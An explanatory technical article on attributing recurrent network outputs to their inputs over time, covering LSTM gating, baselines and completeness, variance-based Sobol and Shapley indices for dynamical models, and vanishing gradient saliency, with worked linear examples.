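# Attributing a Recurrent Network's Output to Its Inputs over Time

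## What does it mean to attribute a recurrent network's output to its inputs?

A recurrent neural network processes sequential data, such as text, speech or the readings of a hospital monitor, one time step at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so an input can affect an output many steps later. Attribution means scoring how much each variable, at each time step, mattered to a given output. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) give an example from brain imaging in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. A person performs a mental task in a scanner, and a recurrent network classifies the task from data with one variable per brain region. The researchers want to know which regions mattered to the classification, and when.

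"Mattered" is a loose word, and much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from it.

### The recurrent update

At each time step t the network combines the new input vector x(t) with the hidden state from the step before:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

The function F and its learned weights stay the same at every step, and h(0) is usually a vector of zeros. In the simplest common version, the Elman network, h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b). Here F computes a weighted sum and applies tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. Sherstinsky (2018), in *Fundamentals of Recurrent Neural Network (RNN) and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network*, derives such updates by sampling a differential equation at regular intervals. A recurrent network is thus a dynamical system in discrete time, like many simulations in physics or hydrology, and both raise the same questions about the influence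 of inputs.

Substituting the update into itself removes the loop. For three steps it gives

h(3) = F(F(F(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3))

Researchers call this unrolling. The result is an ordinary function of all the inputs, so in principle any attribution method for ordinary networks applies to it. But the input x(3) passes through F once, while x(1) passes through it three times and can reach h(3) only through h(1) and h(2). *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) measures the influence of an earlier input x(τ) on h(t) with the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each component of h(t) with respect to each component of x(τ).

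The network computes its output from the hidden state. Some networks give one output at the end of the sequence, such as a diagnosis after a whole recording, while others give one at every step, such as a risk estimate updated each hour. Each hourly estimate needs its own explanation. The reading at hour 5 may affect the estimates at hours 6 and 20 differently, and it cannot affect the estimate at hour 4 if the network runs only forward.

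### The LSTM and its gates

An Elman network multiplies the old state by the same matrix W at every step and applies the squashing function again. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add a separate memory cell c(t) and a set of gates, which are units with values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. The equations below follow *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), except that h(t) stands for the cell's output. The sigmoid function σ produces the gate values, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component.

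| Part | Equation | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Cell input | z(t) = tanh(W_z x(t) + U_z h(t−1) + b_z) | new content for the memory cell |
| Input gate | i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i) | sets how much new content enters |
| Forget gate | f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f) | sets how much old content stays |
| Memory cell | c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ z(t) | adds the new content to the old |
| Output gate | o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o) | sets how much stored content passes on |
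| Cell output | h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) | feeds the output and the next step |

An LSTM carries both h(t) and c(t) forward, so in the general formula the hidden state is the two vectors together.

The name of the forget gate is misleading, since a value near 1 means that the cell keeps its content. Unrolling the memory cell from c(0) = 0 makes its role plain:

c(3) = i(3) ⊙ z(3) + f(3) ⊙ i(2) ⊙ z(2) + f(3) ⊙ f(2) ⊙ i(1) ⊙ z(1)

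What entered at step 1 is scaled by the product of all later forget gates. With a constant gate value of 0.9, about 12% is left after 20 steps, compared with about 37% after 100 steps at 0.99. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the memory of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps, which requires gates very close to 1.

The original LSTM had no forget gate. According to *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), later researchers added one so that the network could reset its state. Greff and colleagues compared the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs, and found that its two most critical components were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the memory cell. Their standard design also has "peephole" connections from the memory cell to the gates, which the table leaves out. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a related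 but simpler design that merges the input and forget gates into one.

Mamba-type state-space models use an update that is linear in the hidden state, with coefficients that depend on the current input. For one input channel, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the recurrence of the first two Mamba versions as h(t) = α(t) h(t−1) + γ(t) B(t) x(t), with output y(t) = C(t)ᵀ h(t). In Mamba-2, α(t) is a single number between 0 and 1 that acts as a forget gate. Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients at every step, so an input k steps back always had the same weight. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the coefficients depend on the input and proved that in the simplest case the result is a gated recurrent network, h(t) = (1 − g(t)) h(t−1) + g(t) x(t), where g(t) is a sigmoid of a linear function of x(t). On a task where the network must copy tokens scattered at random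 among filler, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 97.0% when they replaced the fixed coefficients with input-dependent ones and kept the rest of the architecture the same. Large language models now include such layers; *M²RNN* (2026) describes one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers as common practice in production. This matters for attribution because x(t) acts both as the signal and through the coefficients, so the output is not linear in the inputs even though the update is linear in the state.

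### Input entries, baselines and completeness

An input entry, x(t,i), is the value of variable i at time step t. An attribution map gives each entry a score for one output of the model. Ismail and colleagues test on synthetic sequences with 100 variables and 100 time steps, so the map for a single classification has 10,000 scores. *TIMING* (2025) distinguishes signed maps, where a negative score marks an entry that lowered the output, from unsigned maps, which give only the size of the effect. As *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes, the standard methods score each entry independently, so most maps do not link neighbouring time steps.

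In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of each input's contribution to the output, relative to a baseline input x′. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. For a time series, the baseline might be all zeros or each variable's mean in the training data.

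The same paper calls for completeness, meaning that the contributions should add up to the output at x minus the output at x′. This property is called efficiency in game theory and conservation in work on relevance propagation. Completeness constrains only the total, so a map that assigned the whole difference to a single arbitrary entry would satisfy it.

### A linear example

Take a network with one hidden unit, two input variables u and v, and three time steps:

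h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + u(t) + 2 v(t), with h(0) = 0

The output is h(3), and the inputs are u = (4, 1, 0) and v = (0, 1, −1). Running the network forward gives h(1) = 4, then h(2) = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, then h(3) = 2.5 + 0 − 2 = 0.5. Unrolled, the output is

h(3) = 0.25 u(1) + 0.5 u(2) + u(3) + 0.5 v(1) + v(2) + 2 v(3)

Each coefficient in this line is a sensitivity, which measures how fast the output changes when one entry changes slightly. The sensitivities halve with each step back in time. An entry's contribution is its sensitivity multiplied by its difference from its baseline.

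| Input entry | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution (baseline all zeros) | Contribution (baseline u = 1, v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(1) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| u(2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u(3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| v(1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| v(2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(3) | −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 0.5 | −1.25 |

The entry u(3) has a sensitivity of 1, so raising it from 0 to 1 would triple the output to 1.5. Its contribution against a baseline of zeros is 0, because it already equals the baseline. The entry u(1) has the lowest sensitivity in the table, but its contribution is 1, twice the whole output. Sensitivities are useful for deciding which entry to adjust, while contributions explain how the output of 0.5 came about. It is the difference between upward contributions totaling 2.5 and downward contributions totaling 2.

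Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with investments. If investment x1 returns 1.05 times the money put in and x2 returns 10 times, x2 is the better place for the next dollar. But with 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 in x2, x1 accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and x2 for 10,000.

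The last column of the table uses a different baseline, u = 1, as if that were a typical value. The network's output at that baseline is 1.75, so the contributions now add up to 0.5 − 1.75 = −1.25. u(3), which had no contribution before, now gets −1 because it is one unit below the baseline. The sensitivities are unchanged. A contribution of zero therefore means either that the entry did not differ from the baseline or that the model does not use it, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

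Once the baseline is fixed, the attribution for a linear model is settled. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness and two other common axioms force the contribution to be the gradient times the input, which is the zero-baseline column above. A linear model is a sum of terms that each contain one input entry. If entries get no credit for terms that don't contain them, then by completeness the entry in each term must get all the credit for it. Ancona and colleagues likewise show that the five methods they compare coincide when the model is linear.

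### One prediction or the whole model

The sensitivities in the example are the same for every input sequence, so they describe the model, while the contributions depend on the particular sequence. In a nonlinear network, the sensitivities also change from one sequence to the next, so both kinds of score explain a single prediction.

The terms "local" and "global" are used inconsistently. In most of the literature, as *INSIGHTS* (2026) sets out, a "local" explanation concerns one input and a "global" one concerns the model's overall behaviour. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution, so they would call a contribution to one prediction "global", although most of the literature would call it "local".

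Averaging the absolute scores over a dataset is one way to extend attribution from single predictions to the whole model. *INSIGHTS* points out that for time series this blurs effects that depend on an event or a context. An input that is decisive in rare emergencies, for example, looks minor on average. The average also depends on how much each input varies in the data. Sensitivity analysis of dynamical models starts from this dependence and defines importance by shares of the output's variance.

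### Why the general case is harder

In a nonlinear network, an input can also contribute to the output when the sensitivity to it is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the input is responsible for the entire output, but the sensitivity is zero. The tanh and sigmoid functions in an LSTM flatten out in much the same way at large values, which is a separate effect from gradients fading over many time steps. A single map can't measure both sensitivity and contribution either. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that for piecewise-linear models, no map can, in general, satisfy completeness and also depend only on the weights of the linear piece that the input falls in, as a sensitivity does.

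Gates add a further difficulty because they multiply the stored value. Suppose a forget gate f(t) that depends on v(t) replaces the fixed 0.5 in the example, and there is no separate term for v. Then u(1) = 4 contributes f(2) × f(3) × 4 to the output. With both gates at 0.5, this contribution is 1, as before. If a different v(3) lowers the last gate to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.2, even though u(1) is unchanged. Conversely, v(3) has no effect when the stored value h(2) is zero. Because f(3) × h(2) depends on both factors jointly, any division of it between v(3) and the earlier inputs is a convention.

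Reasonable conventions give different answers. For the function min(x1, x2), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, the amount to divide is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, moves both inputs in a straight line from the baseline to their values and adds up the effect of each input's change on the output along the way. x1 is smaller than x2 all along that line, so it gets the full amount. Shapley values come from switching the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the resulting changes in the output. The output rises only when the last input is switched on, and each input is last in one of the two orders, so each gets one half. Both methods satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

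Gates also make the baseline harder to choose. In the linear case an entry's contribution depends only on its own baseline value, but with gates it also depends on the baseline values of the other entries, because these affect how far the gates open along the way. A baseline of zeros does not represent absent input, since a sigmoid gate with no bias is half open, at 0.5, when it receives zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, notes that a "null" state is ambiguous for a dynamical system. The long-run mean, the mean for that day of the year and a reference forecast are all defensible baselines, but the choice among them changes the question being answered. In a system with many variables, the mean may be a state that never occurs.

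Correlation over time makes this worse. Hourly temperatures change little from one hour to the next, so setting one of them to zero produces a sequence unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that outside the range of the data the model extrapolates, and its gradients there are "unconstrained by training data". Correlation also lets different models fit the data equally well. If u(2) and u(3) were equal in every recorded sequence, a network that computes 0.5 u(2) + u(3) and one that computes 1.5 u(3) would give the same outputs on all the data. Their attribution maps would differ, but each would be correct for its own network.

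A recurrent network's output may depend on a pattern over several steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, imagine a trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak and buying just after a trough. Recognising either takes three consecutive prices. They object that methods which treat every entry as a separate feature ignore the order of time. This objection applies more to the explanation than to the model, since the network still receives the prices in order. But an explanation that gives each price a single score cannot show that the three prices matter only in combination.

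## How is importance defined for a whole dynamical model?

People who run simulators of rivers, reactors or buildings usually want to know which inputs matter over the whole range of conditions the model may be run under. They can use global sensitivity analysis, which gives each input a probability distribution and measures how much of the resulting variance in the output each input explains.

### Shares of variance

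The standard measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input X and an output Y it is

S_X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output for a given value of X, taken over everything else that varies. The index is high when this average changes a lot with X. It also equals the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if X were known. X may be a group of inputs, such as all the values of one variable in a sequence.

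In the linear network from the previous section, h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + u(t) + 2 v(t), suppose that every input entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. The variance of h(3) is then the sum of the squared sensitivities, 6.5625. The entry v(3) accounts for 61% of it, v(2) and u(3) for 15% each, v(1) and u(2) for 4% each, and u(1) for 1%. In the single sequence worked out earlier, the contribution of u(1) was twice the whole output, but u(1) was 4 in that sequence, four standard deviations from the mean. In a typical sequence, u(1) has little effect on h(3).

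The first-order index leaves out effects that an input has only in combination with others, which is a serious gap for gated networks. Take the product of a gate f and a stored value h. Let f be uniform between 0 and 1, let h have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two be independent. The average output is 0 whatever the gate does, because positive and negative stored values cancel, so the gate has a first-order index of 0. But a closed gate blocks the output completely. The total index includes such interactions:

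T_X = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

The total index of X is the share of the output variance that remains, on average, when everything but X is known. It is 0.25 for the gate and 1 for the stored value, whose first-order index is 0.75. The interaction between the two accounts for 0.25 of the variance. Both total indices include it, so they add up to 1.25.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, list the decisions that sensitivity indices can inform. One is which input to measure more precisely to reduce the output's uncertainty the most. When the inputs are independent, this is the input with the largest first-order index. Another is which inputs to hold constant. An analyst can do this without losing information only if those inputs have total indices near zero.

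### Counting an input's whole past

Grandjacques, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices*, object that the few earlier studies of dynamic inputs ignored delayed effects. Their "projection on the past" index replaces the single value with the variable's history up to the time of the output:

S_X(t) = Var(E[Y(t) | X(0), …, X(t)]) / Var(Y(t))

In the linear example, the index is 0.2 for u and 0.8 for v, because v has twice the weight and so contributes four times the variance. The latest value u(3) alone accounts for only 0.15 of the output variance.

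The index is one number per variable and output time, so it does not show which past values mattered. An analyst can recover some of the timing by computing the index for the latest value alone, then for the last two, and so on. If the linear network has been running for a long time, the latest value of u explains 15% of the variance of the hidden state, the last two values 18.75%, the last three 19.7%, and the whole history 20%. With a factor of 0.99 in place of 0.5, it takes about 150 steps to get within 5% of the limit. The speed of convergence therefore measures the model's memory, but only if the inputs are independent over time. If u were constant within each sequence, its latest value would explain as much as its whole history, even in a network that used only the earliest value.

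Grandjacques and colleagues prove that the index converges when the inputs are stationary (their statistics don't change over time) and the output depends on a fixed number of past steps. The share explained by the last K values is then the same at every time t. It can only grow with K and cannot exceed 1, so it has a limit. For models with unlimited memory, they prove convergence only in particular cases, including the linear one, so the result does not automatically apply to an LSTM. In their test model, Y(t) = 0.2 Y(t−1) + 0.3 X(t) + Z(t), the index settled after about three steps. When the index settles this quickly, long sequences don't need to be simulated.

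### Pick-and-freeze estimation

Computing E[Y | X] directly would take many model runs for each value of X. Pick-and-freeze needs only pairs of runs. To find the index of u when u and v are independent:

1. Draw a sequence for u and a sequence for v, and run the model to get an output Y.
2. Keep the sequence for u ("freeze" it), draw a fresh one for v, and run the model again to get Y′.
3. Repeat this for N pairs.
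4. Divide the covariance of Y and Y′ by the variance of Y.

The two runs in a pair share only u, so their outputs covary only through u, and their covariance is exactly Var(E[Y | u]). In the linear example, the covariance is 1.3125, the sum of the squared sensitivities to u. Dividing it by the output variance, 6.5625, gives a first-order index of 0.2 for u. The same method also gives the total index of u, which is 1 minus the first-order index of v.

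The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and freezing a whole sequence takes no more computation than freezing one value. The estimation error is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. These runs are quick for a trained network but can take too long for a simulator. In *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024) study a code that simulates 50 years of deposits in a nuclear plant's steam generator and takes about five hours per run. They ran it 1,000 times, fitted a polynomial approximation to the results, and used the approximation to compute the Sobol indices over time.

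### Correlated inputs

Pick-and-freeze as described requires independent inputs, but the variables in a time series are seldom independent. If u and v are correlated, drawing a new v without regard to the frozen u removes that correlation, and the covariance no longer equals Var(E[Y | u]).

Grandjacques and colleagues solve this for Gaussian inputs. They use linear regression to split the other inputs Z into a part predicted by the history of X and a remainder W, which is independent of X because the inputs are Gaussian. They then hold X and the predicted part fixed and redraw only W. To get a new W, they simulate a second, independent set of inputs and subtract from its Z the part predicted by its X. The model can be anything, including a recurrent network. The method's weakness is the Gaussian assumption. With other distributions, the remainder is uncorrelated with X but may still depend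 on it. For example, its spread may grow when X is large.

Suppose that u(t) and v(t) are Gaussian with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5 within each time step, and that different steps are independent. Then v(t) = 0.5 u(t) + w(t), where w(t) is independent of u and has variance 0.75. The new input at each step is u(t) + 2 v(t) = 2 u(t) + 2 w(t), which has variance 4 + 3 = 7. The decay over time multiplies all parts equally and drops out of the ratio, so the index of u is 4/7, or 0.57. Redrawing v independently of u would give 2/7 instead. The same calculation for v gives 6.25/7, or 0.89.

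The two indices add up to about 1.46 because they overlap. Of the 7 units of variance, 0.75 can be explained only by u, 3 only by v, and the remaining 3.25 by either variable, so both indices include it. Grandjacques and colleagues accept this, noting that each index still lies between 0 and 1 but the sum need not be 1.

Shapley effects avoid the double counting. They apply the Shapley value to the explained variance. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of the first-order and the total index, so each variable gets half of the overlap. The formulas that Iooss and Prieur give for a linear model with two Gaussian inputs yield the following values for u and v:

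| Measure | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.89 | 0 and 0.75 |
| Total index | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.11 and 0.43 | 0.25 and 1 |
| Shapley effect | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.125 and 0.875 |

The network is the same in all three columns. At a correlation of −0.5, u has a first-order index of zero, although the network uses it just as before. When u is one unit higher, v is on average half a unit lower, and since v has twice the weight, the two effects on the output cancel. These indices therefore depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the model, and they change when the model is applied to new data.

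An input that the model doesn't use can also score above zero. Iooss and Prieur show that if a model's output is X1, an unused input X2 with correlation ρ to X1 has a first-order index of ρ² and a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, or 0.81 and 0.405 when ρ is 0.9. Of the three measures, only the total index is zero for X2. But the total index also approaches zero for every input that the other inputs nearly determine, even if the model relies on it. In a record of hourly temperatures, each hour may have a total index near zero, although the model would be useless without the whole record.

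Grandjacques and colleagues applied their index to the temperature of a classroom in summer, with hourly temperatures outdoors and in the surrounding rooms as inputs. They fitted a linear model and used 5,000 samples. The outdoor temperature and the temperature in the room above had the highest indices and by far the largest random fluctuations. The corridor temperature was also important, although its fluctuations were small. They attributed this to its covariance with the other inputs and its relation to the output. Since the outdoor temperature influences all the other inputs, its index also includes the effect of heat that reaches the classroom through the neighbouring rooms.

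### Outputs that are trajectories

S_X(t) concerns the output at one time. When a network or simulator has an output at every time, the obvious approach is to compute a Sobol index for each. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026), which analyzes the Klausmeier model of dryland vegetation, still takes this approach, defining both indices at each time point and presenting them as curves.

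Curves of pointwise sensitivity indices over time can be misleading. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes* (Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith, 2017) analyses a damped oscillator with three uncertain parameters: the damping rate, the frequency and the starting position. The pointwise total index of the damping rate rises over time, but the paper calls this rise largely an artifact. The oscillation is dying out, so damping is gaining a larger share of a variance that is approaching zero. Because each pointwise index is a share of the variance at its own time, its values at different times are not directly comparable. Pointwise indices also ignore the correlation between the output at different times.

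Alexanderian and colleagues define a parameter's importance over a time window by dividing the explained variance summed over time by the total variance summed over time. This equals the average of the pointwise indices, weighted by the output's variance at each time. For the oscillator, the resulting indices settle quickly as the time window grows. If an analyst fixes the unimportant parameters at randomly chosen values, the expected relative error over the whole trajectory equals the total index of those parameters. However, the weighting gives little influence to times when the output varies little, even if those are the times the user cares about.

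Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, derive the same index in a different way. They consider all indices that weight the output's covariance matrix with a fixed matrix, and prove that equal weights on the diagonal are the only choice that leaves the index unchanged when the output vector is rotated. Their example is a mass on a spring, observed at 800 times, with four uncertain parameters whose order of importance changes repeatedly over time. Over the whole trajectory, the spring constant has an index of 0.21, the mass 0.08, the starting position 0.06 and the damping 0.002. These first-order indices add up to 0.35. Because the parameters are independent, interactions between them must account for the other 65% of the variance.

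Both papers start from the covariance between different times, but their final index uses only the variances at each time. An index that keeps the covariances can give a very different answer. Suppose the output is 2a + b at one time and −2a + b at the next, where a and b are independent with variance 1. Then a explains 80% of the variance at each time, and also 80% of the two variances added together. If the covariances are included, the denominator is the variance of the sum of the two outputs. That sum is 2b, so the index attributes all of the variance to b. In general, the index with all covariances is the ordinary Sobol index of the output's total over time. It suits cases where the total matters, such as daily energy use. It would be a poor choice for a patient's blood pressure, because a drug that causes a dangerous peak followed by an equal trough would appear to have no effect.

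In the linear network, the effects of u and v fade at the same rate, so their shares are 0.2 and 0.8 at every time and under either way of adding them up.

Some indices fall between a separate index for each time and one for the whole trajectory. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) uses "limited-memory" Sobol indices, normalised over a prediction horizon, for a model of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes. The stated reason is that pointwise indices may miss the system's memory and the correlations between times.

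### A common framework

Sobol indices and the attribution methods of machine learning developed largely separately. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) brought them together for models that output a single number. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, September 2026) extended that work to trajectories. A Hilbert space lets one add whole functions and measure their lengths and the angles between them, as with ordinary vectors. In this framework, the effect of an input is a curve over time.

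An explanation starts with a masking operator, which turns the model into one that depends only on a chosen subset of inputs. The operator can set the removed inputs to a fixed baseline or average the model's output over replacement values. These values can be drawn independently of the remaining inputs (marginal replacement) or from values that are plausible given those inputs (conditional replacement).

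A behaviour operator then sets the quantity to explain, which may be the prediction for one case, the expected loss (the model's average error), or the variance of the prediction together with its covariance between times. Finally, an interaction operator assigns joint effects to the inputs. A "pure" effect leaves interactions out, a "full" effect gives the whole interaction to each input involved, and a "partial" effect splits it evenly among them, as the Shapley value does. For the gate and the stored value above, the pure effects on the variance are 0 and 0.75, the full effects are 0.25 and 1, and the partial effects are 0.125 and 0.875.

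Most of the familiar methods are combinations of these choices:

| Method | Replacement of removed inputs | Quantity explained | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, interventional | marginal | one prediction | split evenly |
| Shapley values, observational | conditional | one prediction | split evenly |
| Permutation importance | marginal | expected loss | full amount to each input |
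| Conditional permutation importance | conditional | expected loss | full amount to each input |
| First-order Sobol index | marginal | variance | left out |
| Total Sobol index | marginal | variance | full amount to each input |
| Projection-on-the-past index | conditional | variance | left out |
| Shapley effects | conditional | variance | split evenly |

Langbein and colleagues classify the first six methods, and the classification of the other two follows from their definitions. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one input's values are shuffled between cases. An input that changes the predictions a lot without making them more accurate can therefore score high on variance and low on permutation importance.

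The table lists marginal replacement for Sobol indices because the classical theory assumes independent inputs, for which marginal and conditional replacement are equivalent. They differ when the inputs are correlated. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices for u and v are 1/7 and 4/7 under marginal replacement, but 4/7 and 6.25/7 under conditional replacement. The marginal indices add up to less than 1 because neither includes the covariance between the two variables' effects.

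For trajectories, the framework adds a kernel K(t, s), which determines how much the effect at time s counts in the explanation for time t. An identity kernel keeps every time separate. A kernel that decays with the distance between t and s smooths the effects over neighbouring times, while a constant kernel gives all pairs of times equal weight. Integrating the result over t yields a single score.

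The paper's first theorem applies when this single score explains a prediction. The score is then a weighted sum of the effects over time, and the kernel determines only the weights. If one input's effect is at least as large as another's at every time, it therefore ranks at least as high under any kernel without negative values. The theorem does not extend to variance or loss. For example, with the outputs 2a + b and −2a + b, a leads b by 80 to 20 under an identity kernel but scores zero under a constant one.

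According to the second theorem, if the inputs are independent, applying a constant kernel to the covariances recovers the first-order and total Sobol indices for trajectories. These are the indices that include covariance between times. Langbein and colleagues credit these indices to Alexanderian and to Gamboa, but the indices in those two papers correspond to the identity kernel.

Langbein and colleagues first tested whether the method can recover known effects. They simulated a patient's biomarker with three inputs and a weak interaction that accounted for about 2.4% of the variance, then trained several kinds of model on noisy data. With 10,000 training samples, the nonlinear models recovered the effects of the three inputs with errors of 2% to 6%, and the interaction with errors of 16% to 37%. When they applied the method to the true formula instead of a trained model, the error for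 the interaction was about 1%. Most of the interaction error therefore came from the trained models, and an explanation of a model that has learned an interaction badly will also describe that interaction badly.

Other experiments compare kernels. In a simulated market, a price shock starts at a known moment, and a symmetric smoothing kernel assigns the shock influence before it happens. A causal kernel, which uses only times up to t, removes this error, but it is not symmetric, so it does not meet the paper's own definition of a kernel. In the biomarker example, switching to a kernel based on the output's correlations reverses the ranking of two inputs when the quantity explained is variance or loss.

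The paper also explains a model of stock market volatility on 13 July 2022. It finds that an indicator for economic announcements has its effect at 14:00, and links this to the release of the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a report on economic conditions, at that hour. But the paper defines the indicator as covering Federal Reserve meetings, inflation figures and employment reports, not the Beige Book. The effect at 14:00 more likely reflects what the model learned from days with Federal Reserve meetings, when decisions come out at that time. The model also explains only 12% of the variation in new data, so the curves are a much better description of the model than of the market.

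For a single household's electricity demand, pointwise total indices peak in the morning and evening. The correlation kernel lowers and broadens these peaks, and for national demand in Great Britain it produces nearly flat curves. Langbein and colleagues conclude that the national grid should plan its reserves by the day instead of by the hour. But the flatness comes partly from the kernel itself, which averages over the whole day because national demand is strongly correlated across it.

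In all these experiments, as in the oscillator, spring and steam generator examples, the inputs are fixed numbers, such as the previous day's volatility, and only the output changes over time. Grandjacques and colleagues consider inputs that change over time, but analyze one output time at a time. In a recurrent network, both the inputs and the outputs change over time. Langbein and colleagues leave inputs that change over time to future work, which would need a way of masking part of a sequence. The existing definitions are enough to measure the importance of whole variables. Adding up the explained variance used to compute S_X(t) over all output times, and dividing by the total variance, gives one share for each variable's entire history.

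## What do gradients through time measure, and do they miss early inputs?

The gradient of the output with respect to an input entry measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that entry. Training a network already requires gradients, so this one takes little computation. Researchers often use the absolute values of these gradients as an attribution map, called a saliency map. In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early input passes back through all the later hidden states.

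### The product of Jacobians

Suppose the network computes its output y from the last hidden state, h(T). A small change in x(t) changes h(t), which changes h(t+1), and so on up to h(T) and y. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

∂y/∂x(t) = ∂y/∂h(T) × ∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) × … × ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t) × ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) calls the last factor the input Jacobian and the factors that link one hidden state to the next the recurrent Jacobians. In the linear network h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + u(t) + 2 v(t), every recurrent Jacobian is 0.5 and the input Jacobian for v is 2, so the gradient of h(3) with respect to v(1) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.

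The gradient for an input 50 steps before the end includes a product of 50 recurrent Jacobians. It falls roughly exponentially with distance from the output if these Jacobians mostly shrink the vectors they multiply, and grows if they mostly stretch them. In an Elman network, each recurrent Jacobian is the weight matrix W with its rows scaled by the slope of tanh, 1 − h(t)². A unit with a value of 0.9 has a slope of 0.19, so the gradient through it can fall to about a fifth in one step.

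The LSTM has a better route. Its memory cell c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ z(t) passes a change in c(t−1) directly to c(t), scaled only by the forget gate f(t). Indirect routes run through the cell output h(t−1), which feeds the gates and the cell input, and these routes involve the weight matrices. Ismail and colleagues argue that the indirect terms die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrices is below 1, which leaves the direct route. A change at step t then reaches c(T) multiplied by

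f(t+1) ⊙ f(t+2) ⊙ … ⊙ f(T)

With a constant gate value, about 0.005 of the gradient is left after 50 steps if the value is 0.9, and about 0.6 if it is 0.99. Ismail and colleagues' approximation for one step also includes the output gate and the slope of tanh. Multiplying this approximation over many steps would exaggerate the decay, because on the direct route these two factors apply only once, when the content leaves the memory cell.

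An LSTM's stored content shrinks by the same product of forget-gate values as the gradient does. If the gates stay at 0.9, the gradient 50 steps back is tiny because the network has kept almost nothing from that step. A gradient map that is blank in the early steps may therefore correctly show that the network kept little of those inputs.

### Vanishing saliency

Ismail and colleagues call the fading of early scores "vanishing saliency". They tested for it on their synthetic sequences of Gaussian noise, which have 100 variables and 100 steps. They added 1 to the entries inside a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the box distinguishes the classes. The box lay in the first 30 steps, in steps 30 to 70, or in the last 30.

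They also proposed a remedy, input-cell attention, which changes the network. At each step t, a small two-layer network assigns weights to all the inputs so far:

A(t) = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ X(t)ᵀ))

X(t) stacks the inputs x(1) to x(t), and the softmax makes each row of the weights A(t) add up to 1. The LSTM then receives the weighted averages A(t) X(t) in place of x(t). The last step can use the first input directly, so the gradient can reach that input without going through the long product.

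The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by the overlap between its saliency map and the input data. Two other designs compute the final output from the hidden states at all time steps. Max pooling takes each unit's largest value over time, and self-attention takes weighted averages.

| Network | Early signal | Middle signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
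| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |
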